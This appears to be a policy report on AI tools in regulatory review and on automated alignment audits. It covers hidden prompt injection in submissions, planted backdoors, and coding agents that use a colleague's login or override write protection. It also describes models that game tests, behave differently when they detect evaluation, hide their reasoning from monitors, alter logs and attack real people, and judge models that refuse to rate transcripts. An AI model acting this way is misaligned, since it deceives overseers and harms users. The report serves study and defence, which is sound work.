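Agencies can make scanning easier by controlling file formats. The FDA already requires trial data in standard tables, which leave less room for extra text than a free-form report. An agency could also reject any document whose stored text differs from the visible page and ask for a clean copy. Most mismatches would be innocent leftovers from editing or conversion, so it would be a mistake to accuse applicants automatically.

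Instructions aimed at an AI tool are harder for an agency to catch in long submissions. A conference paper might have 20 pages, and a reviewer is supposed to read them all. A reactor application can run to many thousands of pages, so it may be that nobody reads an instruction in plain sight. When Elsa 4.0 converts scanned attachments to text, it may also pick up faint or tiny print that a reader would skip. Comparing the text with the scanned image would not reveal a discrepancy, because the print is on the page.

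A review tool may also read documents that don't come from the applicant, such as published papers, public comments or reports of device failures. The agency may be unable to penalize the people who wrote them, and a competitor could want a product to fail. The results from Tomazini and colleagues are less comforting for these documents, because hidden text turned acceptances into rejections in 81% of tests even with a warning. Agencies should scan outside documents as carefully as submissions and show the reviewer which source each criticism came from.

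Hidden instructions pose a greater risk when the AI tool is an agent, because agents can do more than write a misleading summary. David C recommends assuming that whoever wrote the text a model reads could use any tool the model can use. At the FDA, an agent that reads one company's file and has access to a rival's could in principle copy the rival's trade secrets into a draft letter. No such leak has come to light, and a person would normally read the letter before it was sent.

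David C endorses the rule that a model reading someone's document should have no more access than that person has. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent from comparing a new application with confidential older ones, which is one of the main reasons to have the agent. An agency could avoid this problem by splitting the work between two models. The first would read the submission with no access to anything else and fill in a fixed form, with entries such as the dose and the number of patients. Ordinary software would check the form, and the second model would search the archive using only those entries. A hidden instruction could still make the first model enter a false number, but it could not easily reach the second model through a field that accepts only digits.

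## Rules for agencies that review with AI

Scanning files for hidden text, planting errors and testing a second model all take staff time, so a hurried agency is more likely to do them if a rule requires it. In the United States, the main rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, one on using AI (M-25-21) and one on buying it (M-25-22). Both apply to independent regulators such as the NRC and the SEC as well as to departments such as HHS. As of 24 June 2026, OMB had listed no replacement for either.

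### What makes a tool "high-impact"

OMB's memorandum on AI use, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI. A tool is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, civil rights, human health or public safety. An agency must test a high-impact tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its users and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, the agency must also offer affected people a human review or an appeal, and let users and the public comment.

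The impact assessment is the most demanding requirement for an agency. Staff have to compare the tool's expected benefit with the existing process, get a review from a colleague who didn't help develop the tool, and have an official sign to accept the risk. For SimplifAI, the NRC might have to compare reviews done with and without the tool. It has not published such a comparison. An agency that can't see a model's code can test the model by sending it questions and studying the answers. Agencies had until early April 2026 to document these practices for a tool or stop using it.

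Drug and reactor decisions clearly affect health and safety, so the dispute is over whether a review tool's output is a principal basis for them. OMB acknowledges in a footnote that AI can contribute to such a decision without being a principal basis for it. But OMB also states that a tool can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so it isn't enough for the FDA to reply that people make its decisions.

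OMB's two memoranda also word the definition differently. The one on buying AI paraphrases "a principal basis" as "the primary basis". That is narrower, because a decision can have only one primary basis but several principal ones, and a summary of the safety data might be one of those. Since the buying memorandum takes its definition from the other, the broader wording should prevail.

Under either wording, the label depends on how much reviewers rely on the tool, which an agency can't learn from its own instructions to staff. In the British breast-screening study, using the AI made readers much less likely to catch the cancers it had missed. An AI summary with a similar effect on drug reviewers would influence their decisions, even if the agency didn't intend it to. An agency could get some evidence about which label is right by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

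### How agencies label their own tools

HHS listed nearly 450 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory and labelled two of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. Both tools verify people's identities and neither is at the FDA, so Elsa does not have the label. HHS presumed another 13 uses to be high-impact and then decided they weren't. High-impact uses made up 23% of the inventory at Homeland Security, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at Veterans Affairs.

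Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that HHS appeared to be using the phrase "a principal basis" as a workaround. He also complained that the department's justifications were only two sentences long. HHS did not presume that one planned tool, which would do a "first cut at scoring" essays from scholarship applicants, was high-impact.

HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its inventory doesn't have enough information to show whether the department misclassified anything. Some agencies may simply have few high-impact uses to report. NASA reported one out of 425. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution was surprised to see so few at a health department, but she also told FedScoop that HHS's inventory was among the more detailed for 2025.

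There is also a case for limiting full assessments to a small category of AI uses. The FDA's listed uses of AI grew by 148% in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. If every use needed a full assessment, the few people who can test a model properly might spend their time on low-risk tools, such as software that tidies up meeting notes.

That argument has been weaker for Elsa since May 2026, when the FDA began connecting it to the submission archive. When reviewers chose every file themselves, the FDA could reasonably describe a summary as an aid. Software now chooses some of the files, so it has more influence over what a reviewer sees. The 2025 inventory predates this change, but OMB allows an agency's chief AI officer to reconsider a label at any time.

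The NRC gives a purpose and a stage of development for each of the four tools in its public inventory, but no impact label. SimplifAI may be the strongest candidate for one because it sorts an application's technical sections into bins, and the bin could be the main reason a specialist reads a section quickly, although a manager can check the sorting. The agency has been cautious about adopting AI, and Basia Sall, its chief data officer, told FedScoop (2026) that going too fast "would actually set us back". The Commerce Department, which includes the USPTO, left the high-impact category out of its 2025 inventory.

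The memorandum doesn't require an impact assessment or an independent review for a tool that lacks the label, though an agency can still test the tool, as the FDA does with REN Bench. Applicants can't enforce the memorandum, because OMB specifies that it creates no rights for the public.

An agency can still use a tool with the label without meeting some of the requirements. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement for a particular tool if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The agency must recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of the reasons for it.

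Two agencies have since moved towards looser rules. In August 2026, the federal personnel office (OPM) advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026). But OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening if the output is a principal basis for the decision. In October, Homeland Security authorised its chief AI officer to waive any requirement in its AI policy, even a ban on a particular use, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

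### What agencies can demand from suppliers

Most of the rules on buying AI apply whether or not a tool is high-impact, so they cover more review tools than the rules for high-impact AI do. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to older ones they extend after that date. Contracts must include protections against lock-in, OMB's term for when switching suppliers costs too much. These protections can include help with the handover, data and models that the agency can move elsewhere, rights to code written under the contract, and clear prices.

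Contracts must also let the agency test the tool regularly. For independent tests, the agency must use data that the supplier can't see and that resemble its real work as closely as possible. This is a good rule for a review tool, since a supplier that knew the test questions could tune the model to them. OMB encourages but doesn't require agencies to make suppliers meet a performance standard before releasing a new version, or restore the old version if the new one falls short.

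OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) added requirements for language models. Suppliers must provide a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks or test results, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The memorandum's main purpose is to keep political bias out of the models, but it also suggests that agencies may ask which outputs the supplier's safety filters restrict. The answer could help a vaccine reviewer judge whether a model is likely to omit details about a pathogen. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

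The General Services Administration (GSA) went further with a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Suppliers have seven days to report a material change that significantly increases a model's bias, weakens its safeguards or makes it less accurate, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause covers chatbots, agents and document software in which a language model is a material feature, and that formal rulemaking will follow.

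A new model can be as accurate on average as the old one but miss different flaws, which reviewers may not think to check for. The notice requirement might not oblige the supplier to report this change, so the agency would have to find it with its own tests.

No federal acquisition rule covers how agencies use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Bidders want a favorable government decision, as other applicants do, so they have much the same incentive to tailor their writing to the AI that reviews it.

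### Europe's medicines agencies

In August 2024, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, and the heads of the national agencies issued *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* for regulators' staff. EMA's factsheet *4 principles for safe and responsible use of LLMs* summarizes them. Staff should enter data safely, think critically and cross-check outputs, keep their knowledge up to date, and know whom to consult and where to report problems.

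These principles make the individual user responsible, whereas OMB's rules put most of the duties on the agency. The principles usefully cover everyday uses, such as a reviewer requesting a summary, without anyone having to decide whether the tool is high-impact. But cross-checking seldom reveals omissions, and training did not fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial, so an agency needs to test its tools as well as instruct its staff.

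EMA's *Multi-annual artificial intelligence workplan* describes several kinds of tools that European regulators are developing and introducing. Some search for information about regulatory processes, and others help with personal productivity, automate procedures or analyse data to inform decisions about medicines. An applicant can learn from these descriptions what the tools are for, but not how often a search misses an important precedent.

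The EU's AI Act has stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, including one that explicitly mentions automation bias. The people who oversee such a system must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, particularly when it provides information or recommendations for human decisions, as a review tool does.

However, the Act applies these requirements only to certain products, such as some medical devices and machinery, and to a list of uses that includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Assessing an application for a new medicine is not on the list, so a tool that searches or summarises such applications almost certainly falls outside the high-risk rules. Even for listed uses, the Act exempts many systems that only do preparatory work. Murovec (2024), in *European Medicines Agency issues guidance on AI use in pharma regulatory science*, points out that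 the EMA's principles rely on the Act's definitions, but using those definitions does not make the high-risk duties apply. The agencies could still choose to adopt the duty on automation bias.

### When a court can overturn a decision

A US agency must be able to give reasons for its decisions, whatever label its tool has. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The test, which Judge Lin applied to the Pentagon, comes from a 1983 Supreme Court case about car safety, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. An agency can fail it by ignoring an important part of the problem, contradicting the evidence, relying on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or reaching a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment. The court considers the reasons the agency gave at the time, not reasons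 its lawyers think of later, and it usually defers to the agency on technical questions.

An agency does not fail this test just by using a language model. If a model's summary omits a sign of liver damage and the reviewer's assessment never discusses the liver, a court could find that the agency ignored an important part of the problem. The court would reach the same conclusion if a human reviewer had skipped the page that reported the sign.

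Courts are better placed to correct wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals. A company has a reason to search the file for the FDA's mistakes if its drug is rejected, but not if the drug is approved because the agency missed a flaw. Patients and doctors often can't sue, because they must show that the decision harmed them or is about to. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it had not shown such a harm. Nuclear licensing is more open to challenge, since people who live near a proposed reactor can ask for a hearing.

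It is less clear whether an AI summary belongs in the administrative record. The record should contain the material the decision-makers considered, but courts usually leave out drafts and internal discussion. A summary of the applicant's documents resembles a memo from a junior colleague, so a court would probably leave it out. The argument for including an AI output is stronger if the output adds information, such as a risk score or a comparison with other companies' products, and the agency relies on it. An agency that used a score to justify a refusal would then have to explain the score.

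### Why an applicant may never find out

OMB's required practices for high-impact tools do not include telling affected people that the agency used AI. An applicant who suspects AI was used can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can withhold many internal drafts and can release only the records it has kept.

In its August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, the National Archives told agencies that whether AI use creates a federal record depends on what staff do with the output. It matters, for example, if they rely on the output in a decision, share it with colleagues or put it in an agency system. Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that agencies need not keep material that served only someone's "personal convenience", such as unused query results.

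This is sensible for most uses, since nobody needs a permanent copy of every failed search. It suits review tools less well, because a reviewer may not realise that a summary influenced them. For example, a reviewer might use an AI summary to decide which parts of a file deserve attention, then write the assessment from those parts a month later. They might in good faith treat the summary as rough notes, even though they relied on it to choose what to read. Even if the summary is a record, it may be an "intermediary" record, which an agency is allowed to destroy once it has created the next document.

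The same uncertainty affects the audit trail that FDA officials describe as a safeguard for Elsa. Under the guidance, a log that an agency captures and uses for official business is likely to be a record, while one that an employee keeps only as a personal reminder probably isn't. The FDA could settle the matter by requiring staff to keep the log for every review, at least until the deadline for a legal challenge has passed. If a safety problem emerged three years after an approval, staff could also use the log to check whether the tool had searched the relevant file.

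A lawsuit may not reveal how the reviewer used the tool either. Courts rarely let a challenger question officials about how they reached a decision unless there is strong evidence of bad faith.

### The FDA's standard for applicants and for itself

The FDA asks companies for much more information about their AI than it publishes about its own. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance for drug companies that use AI to produce evidence for a submission. The agency recommends that a company define the model's context of use (what the model does and which question it helps to answer) and show that the model is credible for that purpose. Makers of medical devices that contain AI can also ask the FDA to approve a plan that sets out what they may change later and how they will test those changes.

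| What the FDA asks about a company's AI | What is public about Elsa |
|---|---|
| Context of use: the model's role in answering a specific question | General tasks, such as searching, summarising and drafting |
| Credibility: a test plan suited to that role, and the results | The existence of an internal test framework, REN Bench, but no scores |
| Control of changes: what may change and how the company will test it | Some new versions and the move from Claude to Gemini, but no comparison of the two models |

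In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA also released ten joint principles for AI in research, clinical trials, manufacturing and safety monitoring. Digital Watch's *EMA and FDA set AI principles for medicine* describes them as relevant to developers, applicants and companies that already sell medicines. Most of the information the principles cover would be just as useful to have about a regulator's tool.

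The FDA can reasonably reply that an internal aid such as Elsa needs less proof than a model that produces evidence for a product. If a company's model wrongly predicts a safe dose, the error becomes part of the case for the drug, whereas if Elsa misstates the dose, a reviewer can still find the correct figure in the file. The FDA is also lenient about companies' internal tools. Its draft guidance does not cover AI that a company uses for efficiency, such as drafting a submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The agency has also never published error rates for its human reviewers, who miss things too.

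The reply works well for meeting notes and public records requests. It is less convincing for a summary that determines which pages a toxicologist reads. If the summary gets a figure wrong, having the correct one in the file helps only if someone has a reason to open it. Such a summary could affect patient safety, and the exemption for companies would not cover a tool that did.

The draft guidance already contains a way to tell these cases apart. The FDA judges a model's risk by how much the model influences a decision compared with other evidence, and by how serious a wrong decision would be. In one hypothetical example, a model picks out patients who are unlikely to have a dangerous reaction to a drug and so can go without hospital monitoring. The FDA rates this as high-risk because a wrongly cleared patient could have a life-threatening reaction while unmonitored. A review tool that marks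 part of an application as routine can cause a similar mistake, although other specialists may still catch it.

By this measure, the FDA would need almost no evidence to use Elsa for tidying notes, but a good deal to use it for summarising safety data. For each higher-risk task, the agency could publish a page or two giving the context of use, the error rate on closed applications, and the date of the last test. As with the SEC's risk scores, it could withhold details that would help applicants game the tool.

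## How frontier models are used to audit frontier models

A drug regulator works mainly from what a company writes about its product. An AI model can behave in ways that its developer has not noticed and therefore cannot describe, so somebody has to test it in many situations. Developers and some public bodies now use other AI models for much of this testing. In an automated audit, an auditor model sets up situations for the model under test (the target), and a judge model scores what happens. People decide what to look for and read some of the results.

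### An audit step by step

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) used an adapted version to study whether AI coding agents go beyond what their users want.

A person first writes a short instruction, called a seed, for the auditor. In this test, the seed describes a programmer who asks the target to publish some code. The target's own login fails, but a nearby file contains a named colleague's valid login.

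The auditor then plays both the programmer and the computer, so when the target tries to publish the code or open a file, the auditor writes the error message or the file's contents. The auditor reacts to each of the target's responses, for up to three exchanges. Other audits are much longer. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave their auditors 60 turns.

Next, a judge model reads the transcript. Petri's judge normally gives scores from 1 to 10. Lim and Neo used such scores, plus a simpler judge that decided only whether the target had used the colleague's login and whether the decision was close. The judges saw only what the target saw, so the auditor's private reasoning could not affect their judgments. The researchers also checked these judges by hand. Depending on the model, the target used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of every 100 audits.

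Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026. According to Anthropic, it lets users adjust the auditor and the target separately, and an add-on called Dish runs tests with the same instructions and software the target has in real use. Petri now works with Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses Petri as a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

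Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation, has taken over the development of Petri from Anthropic (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted other companies and governments to see Petri's results as neutral, which is hard when one developer controls a test used on its competitors' models.

### What automation makes possible

When it launched Petri, Anthropic argued that models can behave in far more ways than researchers could test by hand. Lim and Neo, who work at a small research company, ran 900 audits across three models, three seeds and 100 starting points. The audits showed that each model had its own weakness. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to take a colleague's login, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around a file's write protection, and Kimi K3 to start changing things when the user had only asked a question.

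Kimi K3 also kept overriding write protection after the instructions explicitly banned it, while the other two models stopped. Its developer, Moonshot, had already reported that the model could be too proactive. An outside team using public data therefore supported a developer's own account of a flaw. This matters because developers usually find such problems by monitoring private traffic that outsiders can't see.

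Automated audits are also easy to repeat. Human teams can search a model for a hidden flaw only once, because afterward they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 sets of auditing tools by running an AI investigator 16 times on each of 56 models with each set, for a total of 11,648 investigations under the same rules.

An AI auditor can also come up with a scenario that a person would be unlikely to write. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator limited to ordinary chat rarely discovered this, since it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the users it invented said they worked there. An investigator with this tool then tested how the model treated staff from different AI companies,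 and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

### How often auditors find planted flaws

Researchers can measure an auditor's success only on models whose flaws they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user, were easy to see. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in certain conversations.

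The researchers made four versions of each behaviour. They planted it with either sample conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. After questioning the target, it had to submit ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another model judged any of them correct.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the planted behaviour |
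|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool that starts the target's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the target continue plain text | 58.0% |

The last three tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never used plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the helper.

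Petri's result is partly due to its standard seeds, which concentrate on high-stakes sabotage and did not suit many of the 14 behaviours. But the investigator also used the transcripts badly. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those runs it spent its questions on ideas that came from Petri. This looks a lot like what happens when people rely on a tool, and it suggests that an AI added to check another AI's output can also become a less careful reviewer.

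Success also depended heavily on how the researchers made the target. Averaged across tools, investigators found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a flawed frontier model would resemble, so the 58% is a poor guide to how a real product's audit would go.

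AuditBench was still in use in November 2026, when *WaXup* (2026) tested a new method on some of the benchmark's smaller models. Better tools have appeared since the original study. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains a model to report what it has learned, and the add-on outperformed every earlier tool on the benchmark. An investigator model stronger than Haiku 4.5 might also improve on the original results.

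*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and had an auditing agent look for them. The agent's success through chat correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily each model stated its own bias. If that holds more widely, scores on planted-flaw tests partly measure how well the researchers trained their models not to disclose the flaws. A model whose flaw developed by accident might be unable to state it. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that the kind of narrow training they used may leave traces that make a model easier to audit.

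### Combining runs and counting false alarms

Repeating an audit helps when success depends partly on chance. In one group of models hostile to AI regulation, the chat-only investigator identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. If each run independently had a 1 in 16 chance of identifying it, 16 runs would do so at least once about 64% of the time.

Combining different methods can work better than repeating one. Investigators using ordinary chat found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs, while those with Petri's transcripts found it in 41. For a model that withheld information out of concern for animals, chat was more effective, succeeding in 60 runs compared with 37 for the transcripts. If the runs were independent, two chat runs would detect the deferring 46% of the time, while one run of each kind would detect it 74% of the time. One run of each kind would still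 detect the withholding 97% of the time.

The drawback is that someone has to sort the right guesses from the wrong ones. Sixteen runs can produce 160 guesses, and even a successful run may contain nine wrong ones. AuditBench cannot measure the rate of false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator must always submit guesses. The honesty tool created false leads because it often made target models admit to misconduct they were not inclined to commit, and the investigator then pursued those confessions.

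*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) found a similar problem in document checking. Researchers planted absurd statements in documents and asked a language model to find them. When the model had more documents than it could handle, it invented plausible absurdities instead of reporting that it could not finish.

If serious hidden flaws are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms could produce more false findings than real ones. Suppose 5 of 100 models have such a flaw, and an audit finds 58% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound models. Only the 58% is a real figure; the others are invented for illustration. The audit would flag about three models correctly and between nine and ten wrongly. This may be acceptable if people can check each flagged model quickly. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which used models to look for defects in AI tests, argues that missing a real defect is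 worse than raising a doubtful one, since a person can check the evidence cited for each. The argument is weaker for a hidden preference than for a broken test, because a preference may show up in only a few conversations and is much harder to rule out.

### How far to trust the judge

Judge models can agree well with people on questions that have fairly clear answers. In *Hippo* (2026), a judge model decided whether AI agents had really completed tasks on websites or had only got lucky. It matched the human verdict on 183 of 194 tasks (94.3%), excluding six cases where the two human annotators disagreed or could not decide. Agreement was lower, at 84.6%, on tasks that used maps.

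In alignment audits, models have to answer vaguer questions, such as how far an action went beyond what a user wanted. Slater and colleagues had three models from different companies score the same transcripts for three kinds of misbehaviour. The judges' agreement was between 0.63 and 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate agreement, and because models often share mistakes, it doesn't show that the scores are correct. At the error correlation Kohli measured, three judges would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

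People who disagree with an automated judge can also be wrong. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) tested how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on programming tasks. Some of the automated grader's cheating verdicts looked wrong because the model gave an innocent explanation of its solution. A closer look showed that the explanation was false, since the code used different numbers from the ones the model had given. People who check a judge by reading a sample of transcripts may therefore have to check the audited model's work as well as its explanation, which takes much longer.

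Models used as judges also refuse some tasks. Slater and colleagues dropped Claude Sonnet 5 as their judge because it declined so often. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 transcripts and GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9. Most of the transcripts Opus 5 declined involved cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When only one judge gave a score, the researchers used that score. An audit that left such transcripts out would provide the least information about the most dangerous subjects.

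A judge may also rate text more highly when it resembles the judge's own. In the simplest case, this happens without favouritism, because a judge will probably miss a mistake by the target that it would have made itself. As a sensible precaution, Slater and colleagues chose judges from companies that had supplied neither an auditor nor a target.

Lim and Neo used a DeepSeek model as the auditor, and their judge scored audits of the DeepSeek target slightly lower on realism than audits of the other two targets, by about three percentage points. They suspect that the judge and the auditor coming from the same model family contributed to the difference. Since the DeepSeek target's audits scored lower, a shared model family does not always lead to a better score.

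These audits cannot show whether a judge would deliberately go easier on a copy of itself, or on AI models in general. Researchers could easily test this by giving a judge the same transcripts several times, labelling the target as a copy of the judge, a rival model or a human employee, and comparing the scores. Any difference would have to come from the label, because everything else would be identical.

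### The same target with a different score

An audit's result also depends on the material the auditor is given. Slater and colleagues tested this for reward hacking, in which a coding agent faced with an impossible task uses a trick to appear to succeed. When they gave one auditor real software to base its scenario on, one target's average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10, and another's from 3.9 to 1.8. Giving auditors records of how the target had behaved on a related test raised the scores for every pair of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

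A short summary of the related test produced nearly the same increase without any records, probably because the auditor learned from it what kind of task is likely to make a model cheat. The two resources had no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, the other behaviours in the study.

Two audits of the same model are comparable only if the auditor, its materials and the judge stay the same. A developer could choose a set-up that produces low scores and describe it truthfully, much as a company can choose favourable wording in a securities filing. Publishing the full set-up would let others repeat the audit with a set-up less favourable to the developer.

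### Targets that recognise a test

A target that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has grown. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published safety report on the model. Researchers examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, they found signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32% to 36%.

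In one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. This figure may include runs in which the model wondered about a test but did not act differently.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic did not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A rough calculation gives some idea of the scale. Suppose the model behaved perfectly in the 43% of transcripts where awareness shaped a choice, and would otherwise have misbehaved there as often as in the rest. Its true rate of misbehaviour would then be about 1.75 times the measured one. That would not turn a safe model into a dangerous one, but the correction could be much larger for severe misbehaviour if the scenarios that test for it are also the easiest to recognise.

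peralice measured the effect directly for one task. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, and in only 7% after a sentence at the start said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, as it took a couple of days, and the sentence was a much plainer hint than a good audit would give.

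Starting an audit from a real session can make it harder to recognise. Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, cut each one off partway through, and had the auditor continue from there. A judge compared some of these audits with genuine sessions and picked the audit as the real one 42% of the time. In the same comparison, it picked the real sessions that the audits started from 43% of the time, and audits that Petri built from scratch 29% of the time. The target voiced some suspicion of a test in 5 of the 900 audits, no more often than in the real sessions. But this count covers only what the models wrote, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

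Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

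This undermines a common excuse for bad behaviour in a test, that the model knew the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour should count for less when the model suspects a test.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a judge that can read it may learn why the target did something. AISI warned in May 2026 that this evidence could weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from AISI's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than expected.

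Models need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them show any working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while the hardest that any earlier model could solve would take about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could also plan something undesirable without leaving a record.

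AISI found that recent models are also better at keeping a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though this remains difficult for them over tens of thousands of words. The finding does not show how often they do so unprompted. In a separate simulation, newer models more often evaded a monitor that could see their actions but not their reasoning. The most successful model refused to try in most runs, even with its safeguards switched off.

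Developers report the same trend. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) traced part of the change to ordinary progress. As OpenAI's base models get better at predicting text, they can do more reasoning without writing it down, and later training can give them more control over what they write. Neither ability is a direct measure of how easy a model is to monitor, but Wang and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

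Written reasoning is still useful. AISI considers monitoring most valuable when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. Auditors can also examine a target's internal activity, as Anthropic did to detect evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2. In AuditBench, though, such tools did worse on average than ordinary chat on the hardest models, so they can't yet replace reasoning that a judge can read.

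### Models that help to test themselves

In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model to debug the software for the model's own evaluations. This is understandable, because the newest model is often the best programmer available and a developer preparing a release has little time. But it gives the model some influence over its own test. Even a well-behaved model can introduce a mistake into the scoring software, and a badly behaved one could introduce a mistake that favours it.

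Models have tried to interfere with oversight in other settings. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning stayed readable in those cases, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that any of them had successfully tampered with it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* tests Anthropic's pre-release audits on models trained to sabotage the company openly. The finding covers only overt sabotage, and a scoring error that favours the audited model by a few points would look like any other bug.

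Developers can check for such errors and still use the model's help. They can score a saved set of old transcripts with the software from before and after the model changed it, and have a person read every transcript whose score changed. If the changes turned 30 failures into passes and no passes into failures, the developer should find out why before using the software to decide on a release.

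## What AI oversight bodies would face if they used frontier models

Developers and research groups have run most of the automated audits so far. An AI oversight body, meaning a public body that tests AI models or checks their developers' safety documents, could use the same methods. But it would have far fewer staff than a developer, and the model it used for an audit might come from the company it was auditing.

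### Powers and staff in Brussels, London and Washington

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the three main bodies. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require companies to restrict or withdraw them. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows an evaluation when documents are not enough to determine whether a company complies, or when the office is investigating a serious risk at EU level.

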